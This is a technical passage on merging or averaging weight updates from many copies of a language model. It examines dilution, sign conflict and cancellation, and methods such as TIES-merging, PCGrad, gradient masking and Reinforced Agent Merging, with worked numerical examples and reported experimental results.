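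The cosine between the two agents' updates was between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on the checkpoint, and no type of weight matrix exceeded 0.12. Yet the agents had largely changed the same weights, with an overlap of about 65%. Such an overlap is to be expected when both agents put adapters on the same matrices, and evidently it says little about direction. Where both had changed a weight, they had moved it the same way 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. (A cosine of 0.06 would produce almost exactly this figure if the changes followed a bell curve, so it is not independent evidence.)

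McClendon tested whether adapters make any two updates look orthogonal, whatever the agents learned. Random adapters of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001, while two checkpoints from the same run had a cosine of about 0.8. The cosine between the two agents' updates was hundreds of times higher than between random adapters, but far lower than between the two checkpoints.

Neither comparison shows how similar two adapters would be if they had learned the same thing. An adapter consists of two small matrices, one of which starts out random, and at first the adapter can only change the layer along the few directions set by that random matrix. Suppose two adapters of rank 16 start from different random matrices and receive the same gradient. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a common width for a model of this size, their first steps would have a cosine of about 16/4,096, or 0.004. If McClendon's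 two runs started from different random matrices, the cosine understates how much the agents had in common, at least early on. The missing control is a pair of agents trained separately on the same tasks. A developer could avoid the mismatch in starting matrices by sending every copy the same adapter to continue training.

The cosine rose steadily during training, from 0.002 after the first iteration to 0.103 after the ninth, while the updates grew about four times as long. Noise averaging out, as in DiLoCo, can explain only part of this rise. If every iteration had added the same shared step plus fresh noise, a cosine of 0.002 after one iteration would have grown to only about 0.018 after nine. The agents' later steps were probably more alike than their early ones, perhaps because the adapters' random starting matrices mattered less as training went on. Both agents' rewards peaked at the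 fifth iteration and then fell, so some of the similarity may have come from changes that made both agents worse.

McClendon merged the two agents as they stood at their peak, using two merging methods, and compared the results with a single agent trained on both sets of tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed (of 168) | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6% | – |
| Agent trained on easier tasks | 12.5% | 0.38 |
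| Agent trained on harder tasks | 13.7% | 0.52 |
| First merge | 14.3% | 0.45 |
| Second merge | 15.5% | 0.46 |
| Agent trained on both | 16.1% | 0.54 |

The differences in how many tasks the five trained models completed could be due to chance. On the more sensitive partial-credit score, both merged agents did significantly worse than the jointly trained agent and the agent trained on harder tasks. On individual tasks, the merged agents' scores were closer to the average of the two original agents' scores than to the better of the two. This fits dilution, since averaging two almost unrelated updates roughly halves each. McClendon warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the models rank differently on the two measures.

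All of this evidence comes from a single pair of agents, with one run each, low-rank adapters and little training. Both agents were also learning to operate the same apps. If one copy spent a month on tax returns and another spent it on protein chemistry, their updates might well have less in common.

### At what size the shared part takes over

If a mean cosine of 0.1 held across a whole fleet, the shared component would dominate the average from about ten copies. With 1,000 copies, it would account for 99% of the average's squared length. The average would be more than 300 times as long as what any single copy contributed on its own. The other measurements imply very different thresholds:

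| Measurement | Mean cosine between copies | Copies at which the shared part equals the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, forum posts | below about 0.001 | more than 1,000 |
| *Streaming DiLoCo*, start of training | about 0.1 | 9 |
| *Streaming DiLoCo*, most of training | about 0 | very many, if any |
| McClendon, two agents | 0.06 to 0.10 | 9 to 16 |
| *MT-DAO*, slow momentum | at least 0.8 | dominates from the start |

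The stage of training may explain much of this range. Both cosines near 0.1 come from models that were learning something new to all the copies, while the values near zero come from models that had been through many rounds. Each round of averaging adds the shared component to the model, which leaves less of it to learn in the next round. A fleet's mean cosine might therefore jump when its users adopt a new tool and then decline over the following rounds, though nobody appears to have tracked this in deployment.

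One pair of updates cannot establish that a shared component exists, so McClendon's figure has a second interpretation. The updates could be scattered at random over only 100 to 280 directions, which would typically give cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 in size, negative as often as positive. The steady rise during training makes a shared component more likely, but confirming it would require a third and fourth agent. In a fleet of 1,000 copies, a shared component would be much larger in the average than a rare lesson. If the updates were instead crowded into 100 directions, the cross-talk would still be about three times as strong as the lesson.

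### How many directions the updates use

Crowding is hard to see in the published figures because most are mean cosines, in which positive and negative values offset each other. The effective dimension depends on the mean squared cosine, which also reflects how much the cosine varies from pair to pair. *DiLoCo* plots this variation, which was almost zero when the workers drew random samples of the same text and much larger when each had its own cluster of documents. Fleets whose copies do different jobs resemble the second case.

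The random model of the previous section assumes that the idiosyncratic components are equally strong in every direction. Belilovsky and colleagues show that, for a given total amount of noise, this even spread minimises the noise in the noisiest direction. Any unevenness also lowers the effective dimension below the number of weights. Belilovsky and colleagues argue that optimisers that even out the noise should cope better with additional workers. In their experiments with 8 to 96 workers, such optimisers did lose less, by as much as 6% relative to existing methods at 96 workers. Developers can therefore partly control the effective dimension through their choice of optimiser.

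There is indirect evidence that ordinary training is uneven. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) split each layer's averaged update into separate directions and gave them all the same strength before applying the update. With eight workers and a model of 178 million weights, this lowered the final loss from 2.950 to 2.889. Capping the strongest directions at the average strength achieved nearly all of the gain (2.894), while raising the weak ones achieved much less (2.931), so a few strong directions had been dominating the update. The advantage over plain DiLoCo was about three times as large with 128 workers, as one would expect if adding copies makes crowding in those directions worse. But the experiment examined only the average, so the strong directions might equally have been ones that the workers legitimately shared.

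In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 500 adapters, each trained on a different task, for Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. For each layer, they stacked the corresponding matrices from all the adapters and found that 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variation. Adapters rebuilt from these directions alone still worked well, including on tasks not used to find them. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse.

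A whole update can have many more than 16 dimensions, because Kaushik and colleagues count directions separately for each matrix, and every adapter combines them in its own way. As a rough illustration, suppose each weight matrix has 16 shared directions for its inputs and 16 for its outputs. An update to one matrix can then vary along 16 × 16 = 256 dimensions, and an update to 200 such matrices along about 51,000. If only one side of each matrix is restricted and the other has 4,096 free entries, the total is about 13 million.

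Both 13 million and 51,000 are tiny fractions of 7 billion, but the difference between them matters for a large fleet. With a million copies and no shared component, a lesson that one copy learned would be 3.6 times as strong as the cross-talk in 13 million dimensions, but only about a fifth as strong in 51,000. With 1,000 copies, it would still be 7 times as strong in 51,000 dimensions. These ratios are upper limits, because updates may not use all the available directions equally.

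Kaushik and colleagues report similar patterns in the complete weights of 500 image classifiers and 50 versions of the language model LLaMA3-8B, but that evidence is harder to apply here. Before looking for shared directions, they subtract an average for each feature rather than the full weights of a common base model. Much of the structure shared by models with the same base may therefore come from the base itself. The Mistral result does not have this problem because it uses adapters, which are themselves weight updates.

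Some tasks depend more than others on directions outside the shared set. When Kaushik and colleagues trained an image classifier on new tasks using only the shared directions, it reached 89.1% accuracy on photographs of food, against 90.7% with all the weights free to change. On photographs of flowers, it reached 90.1%, against 98.8%. Other copies' updates would interfere less with the part of an update that lies outside the shared directions, but even on flowers the classifier reached most of its accuracy using the shared directions alone.

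Updates can compete in this way even when their overall cosine is small. According to the 2025 work that introduced the merging method Iso-CTS, which McClendon cites, the cosine between two updates was only weakly related to how much merging helped, and updates with a small overall cosine could still overlap heavily in their strongest directions. For example, copies B and C in the three-copy table had a cosine of almost 0, although both had mainly changed weights 1 and 3. McClendon also cites an experiment in which researchers raised the cosine between updates while keeping each model equally good at its own task, and the merged model collapsed.

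The two findings are compatible if a high cosine predicts problems but a low one does not rule them out. Predicting how well a particular lesson would survive averaging requires comparing it with the strongest directions in the other copies' updates, layer by layer. The overall cosine between two updates takes much less computation, but it averages over this detail.

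## When do the updates of different copies oppose each other?

Two updates can overlap heavily without erasing what either copy learned. Copies contradict each other outright only if they learn different answers to inputs that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose some copies learn to write 3 April as 03/04 and others as 04/03, and nothing in the prompt shows which country the reader is in. Then no model can give every reader the format they expect. If the prompt names the country, one model could learn both formats, although averaging the updates may not produce that model.

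### Contradictory answers to the same input

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and let p be the probability that the model answers A. The model calculates p from a score z, using p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a higher z makes A more likely. Language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The slope of this loss tells us how hard each copy pushes on z:

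- A copy that learned A pushes z up by 1 − p.
- A copy that learned B pushes z down by p.

If 90% of the copies learned A and 10% learned B, the average push is

0.9(1 − p) − 0.1p = 0.9 − p

At p = 0.5, the average push is 0.4 towards A. As p rises, the A copies push less strongly towards A and the B copies push more strongly away from it. At p = 0.9, nine copies push towards A by 0.1 for every one that pushes away by 0.9, so the averaged gradient is zero.

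This is cancellation in the strict sense, because every copy still produces an update, but the updates average to zero and the model's weights stop changing. The model still gives each answer the probability with which the copies learned it, so B keeps its 10%. Sampling from these probabilities produces B one time in ten, but always picking the most likely answer never produces it.

The balance at 90% requires the server to average after every step. If each copy instead trains until it gives its own answer 99% of the time, z reaches 4.6 for the A copies and −4.6 for the B copies. Assuming z changes in proportion to the weights, the averaged model has z = 0.8 × 4.6 = 3.7, and the probability of B is only 2.5%. Further rounds give the same result. If the copies train to 99.9%, B drops to 0.4%. With long local training, the minority answer therefore loses most of the 10% probability it would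 have had in pooled training.

### When the context shows which answer applies

If the prompt also contains a marker, such as the reader's country, that differs between the two groups, the simplest model has three weights: a general one that contributes to z in every prompt, and one for each marker that contributes only when that marker is present. The A copies raise the general weight and the A weight equally, while the B copies lower the general weight and the B weight equally. The two kinds of update conflict only in the general weight, although their cosine similarity of −0.5 suggests strong opposition.

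If the server averages after every step, the model eventually learns both lessons, with each answer approaching certainty in its own context, but the minority's lesson takes longer. With all weights starting at 0 and a step size of 1, the probability of answering A in B's context first rises from 50% to 64%, because the majority is moving the general weight. It falls below 50% only after 17 rounds, when the A copies have little left to learn and the B copies are still moving the weights toward B.

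A single merge after long training doesn't give the B copies that time. If every copy trains from zero to 99% on its own answer and the server averages once, the merged model has a general weight of 1.84 and a B weight of −0.23. In B's context, the rarer of the two, z is 1.61, so the model answers A 83% of the time, even though it could have told the two contexts apart.

Multi-task researchers also mark the context. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the network a code for the current task along with each input. They note that this solves the problem in principle, but that several earlier groups still found such networks hard to train. A deployed agent's prompt usually contains a lot about the user and the job, so truly indistinguishable inputs are probably uncommon. Lessons that the model could separate but hasn't yet learned to may be much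 more common.

### Why opposite signs prove little

Engineers often look for conflict between two updates by counting the weights they change in opposite directions. Two unrelated updates change about half of their weights in opposite directions. McClendon's two agents were close to that baseline, changing their shared weights in the same direction 51.9% of the time.

Two copies' updates can disagree on the direction of change for half the weights without cancelling what one copy learned. Suppose one copy's lesson is a change of +1 to each of four weights, and another copy's update is +1, −1, +1, −1. The two updates are orthogonal, and their average is +1, 0, +1, 0. Two weights are back where they started, but the average still moves half as far along the lesson's direction as the first copy did, exactly as it would if the second copy had learned nothing. The agreement on weights 1 and 3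 makes up for the disagreement on weights 2 and 4, so the lesson is only diluted.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, report what they call severe sign interference between two updates to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics. One update came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, and the other from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The two had opposite signs on 44.91% of the weights, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. Weights that either method left exactly unchanged cannot disagree, which may explain some of the gap. They also report a gradient conflict ratio close to 0.5 when they trained with both methods at once, which is about what unrelated gradients would give.

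Keeping only the largest tenth of each update lowered the disagreement to 7.1%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that pruning removes interference, but most of the drop probably comes from the smaller overlap between the pruned updates. They count disagreements as a share of all the weights kept in the reinforcement-learning update, including those that can't disagree because pruning set their supervised change to zero. If the two methods had kept unrelated tenths of the weights, only 10% of the weights kept in one update would also be kept in the other, and about half of those, or 5% of the weights kept, would disagree.

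Yuan and colleagues also found a difference in length between the updates, which seems a more serious obstacle. The supervised update was about 30 times as long as the other, so it dominated any plain sum. They pruned both updates, restored their original lengths and searched for a separate multiplier for each. The merged model matched or beat models trained with both methods on several mathematics benchmarks, using about 3% of the computation. This probably wouldn't have worked if nearly half of what the models learned from the two methods had been contradictory.

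### TIES-merging

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, made sign conflict a standard concern in model merging. They distinguish two ways in which a plain average weakens a weight that matters. Other models may have changed it slightly, for no useful purpose, and these small values pull the average towards zero. Or other models may have changed it substantially in the opposite direction. Their method has three steps:

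1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. Across eleven tasks, models trimmed this way performed about as well as the originals.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the changes that remain. The sign of the total wins, so a large change counts for more than a small one.
3. **Take a disjoint mean.** Average only the changes that have the winning sign, ignoring zeros.

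The server then multiplies the result by a tuned factor and adds it to the base model.

In the three-copy table from the start, trimming removes the small changes that B and C made to weight 2. Only A's change of +0.60 is left, so it keeps its full size instead of shrinking to 0.19. On weight 3, B and C made equal and opposite changes, so the vote is a tie and the method doesn't resolve it. If C's change had been −0.20, the method would have kept B's change and discarded C's.

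TIES-merging therefore addresses both dilution and conflict. Yadav and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component of the method at a time, and the results give some idea of which problem matters more. T5-base is a small language model that they fine-tuned in full, and (IA)³ is a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

| Version | T5-base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.5 | 70.7 |
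| Without trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Without the sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Without the disjoint mean (zeros count) | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Without the tuned multiplier | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Removing the sign election lowered performance by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Removing the disjoint mean or the multiplier, both of which counteract shrinkage, lowered it by 1.9 to 5.2 points. The components interact, so these losses are not simply additive, but in this experiment dilution appears to have lowered performance more than conflict did.

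Results from task arithmetic, an older method that adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by one number, support the same reading. The sum points in the same direction as the average and contains the same sign conflicts. When Yadav and colleagues merged two tasks, plain averaging lost about 10% of the original performance, whereas task arithmetic lost almost nothing. With more tasks, the performance of task arithmetic declined faster than that of TIES-merging, so a multiplier alone did not prevent all of the loss.

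Flipping the signs of the largest changes in a task vector ruined the model, while flipping the smallest 70% or 80% had little effect. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the vote with signs taken from a model trained on all the tasks together, the merged (IA)³ model's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the 73.1 of joint training. The signs chosen by vote could evidently be much better, but the better signs came from training on the pooled data, which merging is supposed to make unnecessary.

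Their measurements also show that a sign conflict is weak evidence of contradictory lessons. Ten models that different people had fine-tuned on the same task conflicted about as often as models fine-tuned on different tasks. Yadav and colleagues suspect that a large network can learn a task in many equally good ways and that different runs find different ones. They also found that the share of weights with a conflict grows as more models are merged, but this would happen by chance too. If each model kept a random 20% of its changes with random signs, 2% of the weights would have a conflict among two models and 46% among eleven.

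### What later tests of merging found

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of each of eight base models on each of eight language-understanding tests, then merged each model's eight copies. The newer base models had 3 to 14 billion weights. Compared with plain averaging, TIES-merging lost less accuracy for three of the base models, by at most 0.7 percentage points, and more for the other five, by up to 9.7. The results depended heavily on which tasks were merged and hardly at all on the merging method.

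Cao and colleagues also checked what predicts a failed merge. Measures of conflict in the weights, including the share of opposite signs and the cosine similarity, barely correlated with failure. Incompatibility between the models' hidden states, the internal activations they compute from an input, correlated strongly. A merged model can have only one hidden state for each input, so if the originals' states are a distance Δ apart, the merged state must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. The paper also derives a more general bound that grows with Δ². These results suggest that merges fail because of conflict over what the model should compute for the same input, as in the two-answer example, and that measuring the weights is a poor way to detect this conflict.

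One of their results may be a case of this. WNLI and RTE both test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. After plain averaging, one model's accuracy on RTE fell only from 89.9% to 88.1%, but on WNLI it fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, far below what guessing would achieve. The merged model may have answered WNLI questions in a way it had learned from another task. Or it may just have given answers in an invalid format, which would count as wrong.

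Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging on twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models. The versions weren't chosen to have separate jobs, so they are closer to a fleet of copies whose work overlaps. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1%, while TIES-merging stayed close to the base model's score. However, they multiplied the TIES update by 0.1 and the task-arithmetic update by 1, so step size may explain some of the difference. They measured general ability on sixteen benchmarks, which gives little evidence of whether any one version's special skill survived.

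The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to methods that handle interference, but it adds that merged models keep their skills most consistently when the tasks are related. How related the tasks are probably matters more than the choice of method.

### Removing conflict from gradients

During joint training, an engineer can intervene at every step. Yu and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative. They note that conflict does no harm by itself, because the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. In their account, it does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then helps the task with the longer gradient less than expected from the gradients, and hurts the other task more than expected.

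Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. If gᵢ and gⱼ have a negative inner product, it replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ

For example, let (1, 0) be the direction that helps task 1 and (−1, 1) the direction that helps task 2. Their average is (0, 0.5), which does nothing for task 1. PCGrad changes the first direction to (0.5, 0.5) and the second to (0, 1). The new average, (0.25, 0.75), helps both tasks.

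This works because the tasks' gradients conflict in one direction but not in another. If the gradients are exact opposites, the projection removes both and training stops, as Yu and colleagues prove for two tasks. They expect this to be rare in practice because gradients are noisy. But two copies that learned contradictory answers to the same input always have exactly opposite gradients on it. If we treated the A and B copies of the first example as two tasks, PCGrad would leave the model at 50%, where it started, while plain averaging would take it to 90%.

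Defining conflict as any negative cosine is also too broad for a large fleet. Among 1,000 unrelated copies, about half of the 499,500 pairs have a slightly negative cosine by chance. Nearly all of these pairs fail Yu and colleagues' sufficient conditions for PCGrad to beat plain averaging after one step. Those conditions require a cosine of −1 if the gradients have equal length, and −0.2 or lower if one is ten times as long as the other. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) also reports that PCGrad works well only if it does the projections in random order, which suggests that the part it removes may not always be the harmful part.

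### Rules that keep only what copies agree on

Other researchers regard disagreement as a sign that a lesson isn't worth keeping. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) compares averaging to a logical OR, because the model can learn a pattern if any one source of data supports it. The paper illustrates the risk with two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with the solutions written in by hand and the other with them marked by red arrows. A network could learn to read both kinds of marking without learning chess.

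The AND-mask updates a weight only if enough sources would move it in the same direction, and otherwise sets the averaged change to zero. When the gradients are random, the squared length of a plain average falls in inverse proportion to the number of sources, but that of the masked average falls exponentially. In a simulation with 3,000 weights and a requirement of 80% agreement, the masked average was always exactly zero with more than 100 sources.

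In the experiment most relevant to a lone copy, Parascandolo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on photographs, treated each image as its own source, and compared 80 at a time. With ordinary averaging, the network memorised the labels. Masking out updates on which too few images agreed prevented this once the agreement threshold was raised slightly. With the correct labels, both networks learned and did well on new images. In another test they shuffled only a quarter of the labels, and the masked network scored well below chance on those images because it gave the true answer instead of the wrong label.

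The mask treats a true and useful fact that only one copy has come across the same way as a shuffled label, because only one copy or example supports each. If one copy in a hundred changes a weight and the rest leave it alone, agreement is 1%, and the mask deletes the change even though no other copy opposes it. If the other copies change that weight at random, the chance of 80% agreement is about one in a billion. *SAND-mask* (2021) is stricter because it also takes into account whether the changes are similar in size.

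In *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to federated averaging. The hard mask made training too slow, so they used a softer one. For each weight, the server calculates an agreement score, which is the absolute difference between the share of copies that raised the weight and the share that lowered it. If the score is below a threshold, the server multiplies the averaged change by the score.

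This improved accuracy in most tests, usually by a percentage point or two. On coloured digits, where each copy's data linked colours to digits in a different and misleading way, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 88.3% with 100 copies. On handwriting from people outside the training set, it rose from 94.3% to 95.6% with 30 copies per round but fell from 96.2% to 95.6% with 10. In some of the photograph tests, each copy had only two of the ten classes, so about two of the ten copies in a round had trained on any given class. Accuracy still rose slightly in most of these tests, which suggests that the soft mask can preserve what a fifth of the copies have learned.

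What only one copy has learned is weakened much more. If one copy in 1,000 changes a weight, averaging leaves a thousandth of the change, and multiplying by the agreement score, also a thousandth, leaves a millionth. TIES-merging would keep the same change at full size if it wasn't trimmed, because the method doesn't count copies that leave the weight unchanged.

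## Does a diluted lesson still affect what the model does?

A weight change that averaging has shrunk to a thousandth of its size still has the same direction, so in one sense the lesson remains in the model. But users see only the model's answers, which may be exactly the same as before the update.

### From weights to answers

In the earlier question with two possible answers, A and B, the probability of A depends on the score z, which is A's logit minus B's (the log-odds of A). Suppose the base model has z = −2, so it answers A 12% of the time. One copy learns that A is correct, and its update adds 6 to z. Before averaging, that copy has z = 4 and answers A 98% of the time.

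Assume that z changes in proportion to the weights and that the other copies' updates have no effect on this question. Averaging then gives:

| Copies averaged | Added to z | New z | Probability of A | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.98 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 10 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.20 | B |
| 100 | 0.06 | −1.94 | 0.13 | B |

As more copies are averaged, the lesson's effect on the probabilities shrinks gradually, but the most likely answer switches at a single point. With 100 copies, a model that always gives its most likely answer responds as if no copy had learned anything. A model that samples from its probabilities gives A about 126 times in 1,000, compared with 119 for a model without the lesson. A developer who could only count answers would need roughly 20,000 from each model to be reasonably sure of the difference, while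 one who could read the probabilities would see it immediately.

The effect of a diluted lesson also depends on how strongly the base model already favored a different answer. If B's logit had been only 0.05 above A's, the same addition of 0.06 would have made A the most likely answer. Dilution is therefore most likely to stop a lesson from changing the answer when the base model was confidently wrong.

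Dilution can further hurt agents because a task may require several correct choices in a row. Suppose a task needs five choices like this one, and the copy that learned the lesson makes each correctly 98% of the time. It then gets all five right 91% of the time. Averaging it with one other copy halves the lesson, which lowers the success rate to 73% on each choice and 21% on the whole task. A fleet could therefore complete far fewer tasks even if its loss gets only slightly worse.

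### Lessons that survive in the weights but not in the answers

Even an undiluted lesson can fail to affect what the model does. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2024) compares two explanations for why merged models do worse than the models they came from. One is information erasure, in which merging destroys much of what each model learned. The other is task interference, in which the information is still in the merged weights but changes made for other tasks prevent the model from using it.

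They set up an experiment in which erasure could not happen. They randomly divided an image classifier's weights into eight equal groups, one per task, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each task, letting it change only the weights in its group. They then merged the eight copies by task arithmetic. For comparison, they merged copies that had been free to change every weight in the same way.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy before merging | Accuracy after merging | Share kept |
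|---|---|---|---|
| Any weight | 92.8% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| Separate groups of weights | 89.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

Keeping the weights separate made almost no difference to the share of accuracy that survived, so overlapping changes were probably not the main problem.

Two updates can interfere even when they change different weights. Suppose a model multiplies each of two input features by its own weight and adds the results, with both weights starting at 0. Copy A trains on an input whose features are both 1, and learns to output 1 by raising the first weight to 1. Copy B trains on an input whose features are 0 and 1, and learns to output 1 by raising the second weight to 1. The two updates are orthogonal and their sum preserves both, but the merged model outputs 2 on A's input. Setting the second weight back to 0 would restore A's answer.

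The experiment does not fully separate interference from dilution, because task arithmetic scales the weight changes for all eight tasks by the same multiplier. If the best multiplier was below 1, every lesson was also diluted. A multiplier below 1 would be best only if the full-size changes interfered with one another, so the two explanations are linked in that case.

Wang and colleagues also tried to recover each task from an ordinary merge. Their method, TALL-masks, builds a mask for each task that marks which weights keep their merged change. A weight keeps it if the task's own change to that weight was at least λ times as large as the other tasks' combined change, where λ is a number tuned for accuracy on that task. All other weights return to their base values. On 20 image tasks, the masked models averaged 90.6% accuracy, which is over 99% of the original fine-tuned models' 91.3%. The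 merged model without masks averaged 60.6%. On 11 language tasks, the masked models recovered 96.2% or 97.5% of the original accuracy, depending on the merging method.

A mask can keep or delete a merged change, but it cannot restore one that cancelled out in the merge. In the three-copy table, the changes to weight 2 sum to 0.57, so a mask could recover nearly all of A's change of 0.60. The changes to weight 3 sum to zero, so no mask could recover B's change. The high recovery is therefore good evidence that the changes from these tasks did not cancel one another much.

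The recovered accuracy is weaker evidence about how much of each lesson the merged weights contained. Building the masks requires the original task vectors, and each mask holds one bit for every weight in the model, so some of the accuracy may come from the masks themselves. The method of choosing weights clearly matters, because a simpler mask that kept the tenth of the weights a task had changed most recovered only 82% on the 20 image tasks. A useful control would apply a task's mask to a merge that left that task out. Any accuracy recovered would have to come from the mask or from the other tasks.

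The masked models also used the full-size sum of the task vectors. In an average of 20, the same changes would be a twentieth as large, so a developer would have to multiply them by 20 after applying the mask. Multiplying them is safe only because the mask has already removed most of the other tasks' changes.

Recovery would probably be harder in a large fleet. If each copy's changes were random and similar in size, a mask with λ = 1 would keep about 23% of the weights with 8 copies, 14% with 20 and 2% with 1,000. The system would also need a separate mask for every copy's lesson and a way to tell which mask to use for each request.

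### Signal dilution in agents trained by reinforcement learning

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of shrinkage without interference from other copies. It used three public agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning. One writes code, one calls software tools, and one, the memory agent, answers questions about long documents.

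The agents had changed very different numbers of weights. The last column below gives the share of each agent's changes we would expect to be unique if the agents had changed weights independently of one another.

| Agent | Weights it changed | Share of these that no other agent changed | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% | 25% |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% | 44% |
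| Memory | 54.3% | 47.5% | 52% |

The tool and memory agents had about as many unique changes as chance would produce. The coding agent had far fewer, so its small update was concentrated in weights that the others also changed.

Yuan and colleagues then added only one agent's unique changes to the base model. This greatly improved performance in that agent's domain and had almost no effect in the other two. When they cut the same changes to a third of their size, as an equal average of three agents would, performance in the agent's domain dropped sharply. The model contained no other agent's changes, so interference cannot explain the drop. They call this effect signal dilution.

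Their merging rule, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), treats each weight according to how many agents changed it by more than 0.00001:

- If no agent did, the weight keeps its base value.
- If one agent did, the merged model gets that agent's full change.
- If several did, the merged model gets the average of their changes, leaving out the agents that did not change the weight.

A second version, RAM+, enlarges the unique changes by up to 20% to make up for what an agent loses in the weights it shares with others. The coding agent gets the full 20%, and the memory agent about 11%.

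On a selection of 12 measures, RAM averaged 64.8 and RAM+ 66.6. Task arithmetic averaged 58.3, and the best older method 63.3. That method combined task arithmetic with DARE, which drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. RAM+ also beat the specialised agents on most of the 12 measures, but some of these differences are small in absolute terms. In one tool-use test, RAM+ scored 70.8 and the tool agent 58.3. The scores on that test move in steps of about 4.2 points, which suggests 24 questions and a lead of only three. Yuan and colleagues also report averages over a wider set of tests:

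| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.1 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| Specialised agent for that domain | 50.9 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 48.5 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 49.3 | 76.5 | 73.9 |
| RAM | 49.6 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| RAM+ | 49.0 | 77.5 | 77.6 |

On these, neither version of RAM beat the specialised agent in any domain, but both came close. RAM kept 87% to 98% of the specialised agents' gains over the base model, while task arithmetic kept 57% to 76%. The difference was largest in memory, where the agent had learned most.

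Keeping changes at full size can make a merged model worse at following general instructions. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with three agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, instruction-following accuracy fell by 1.1 points with task arithmetic, 2.5 with RAM and 3.7 with RAM+. None of the three methods lowered it with the Qwen agents.

The rule depends on some weights having been changed by only one agent, and such weights become rarer as the number of agents grows. When Yuan and colleagues looked at five agents instead of three, the unique share fell from 40.8% to 26.1% for the tool agent and from 47.5% to 21.9% for the memory agent. If 1,000 agents each changed a random 3% of the weights, practically no change would be unique. RAM would still help, because it would average each weight over only the 30 or so agents that had changed it, so a lesson that only one agent had learned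 would shrink to about a thirtieth instead of a thousandth. If each agent changed half the weights, the lesson would shrink to about a five-hundredth. Unlike TIES-merging, RAM would not protect A's lesson on weight 2 in the three-copy table, because B and C also changed that weight slightly.

Wang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. Their masks showed which merged changes mattered to only one task (they call these weights selfish) and which mattered to none. Deleting both kinds raised the average accuracy of the 20-task merge from 60.6% to 65.4%. The two findings may be compatible because they define "unique" differently. Yuan and colleagues' unique changes are in weights that the other agents left alone, and they barely affected the other agents' work. Selfish weights are those where one task's change outweighs the others', and these changes evidently did affect the other tasks.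 A developer would therefore want to know how one copy's change affects results on the other copies' inputs before keeping it at full size.

### Merging more and more models

Published scores can make it look as though more survives a large merge than really does, because they include what the base model could do without any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report that a plain average of 20 image classifiers kept 67.5% of the original models' accuracy. But the base model's accuracy was already about 61% of theirs. We can use their figures to work out how much of the improvement from fine-tuning survived:

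| Tasks | Base model | Plain average | Separate fine-tuned models | Share of the improvement kept | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.4% | 66.5% | 92.8% | 41% | 12.5% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 64.4% | 90.9% | 21% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 61.1% | 91.3% | 14% | 5.0% |

The share kept is close to three times 1/N in each row. This could be because the tasks have something in common, or because a small change to the weights is enough for images on which the base model was nearly undecided. The three sets contain different tasks, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere. A larger classifier kept more of the improvement, 48% with 8 tasks and 22% with 20.

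Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, tested language models from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of PaLM-2 on eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, and merged two, four, six or eight of them. They did the same with a version of PaLM-2 that they had first trained to follow instructions on other tasks. These are the scores of plain averages, where 1 means as good as the separate fine-tuned models on their own tasks:

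| Base model | 2 merged | 4 merged | 6 merged | 8 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2, 1 billion | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| PaLM-2, 64 billion | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
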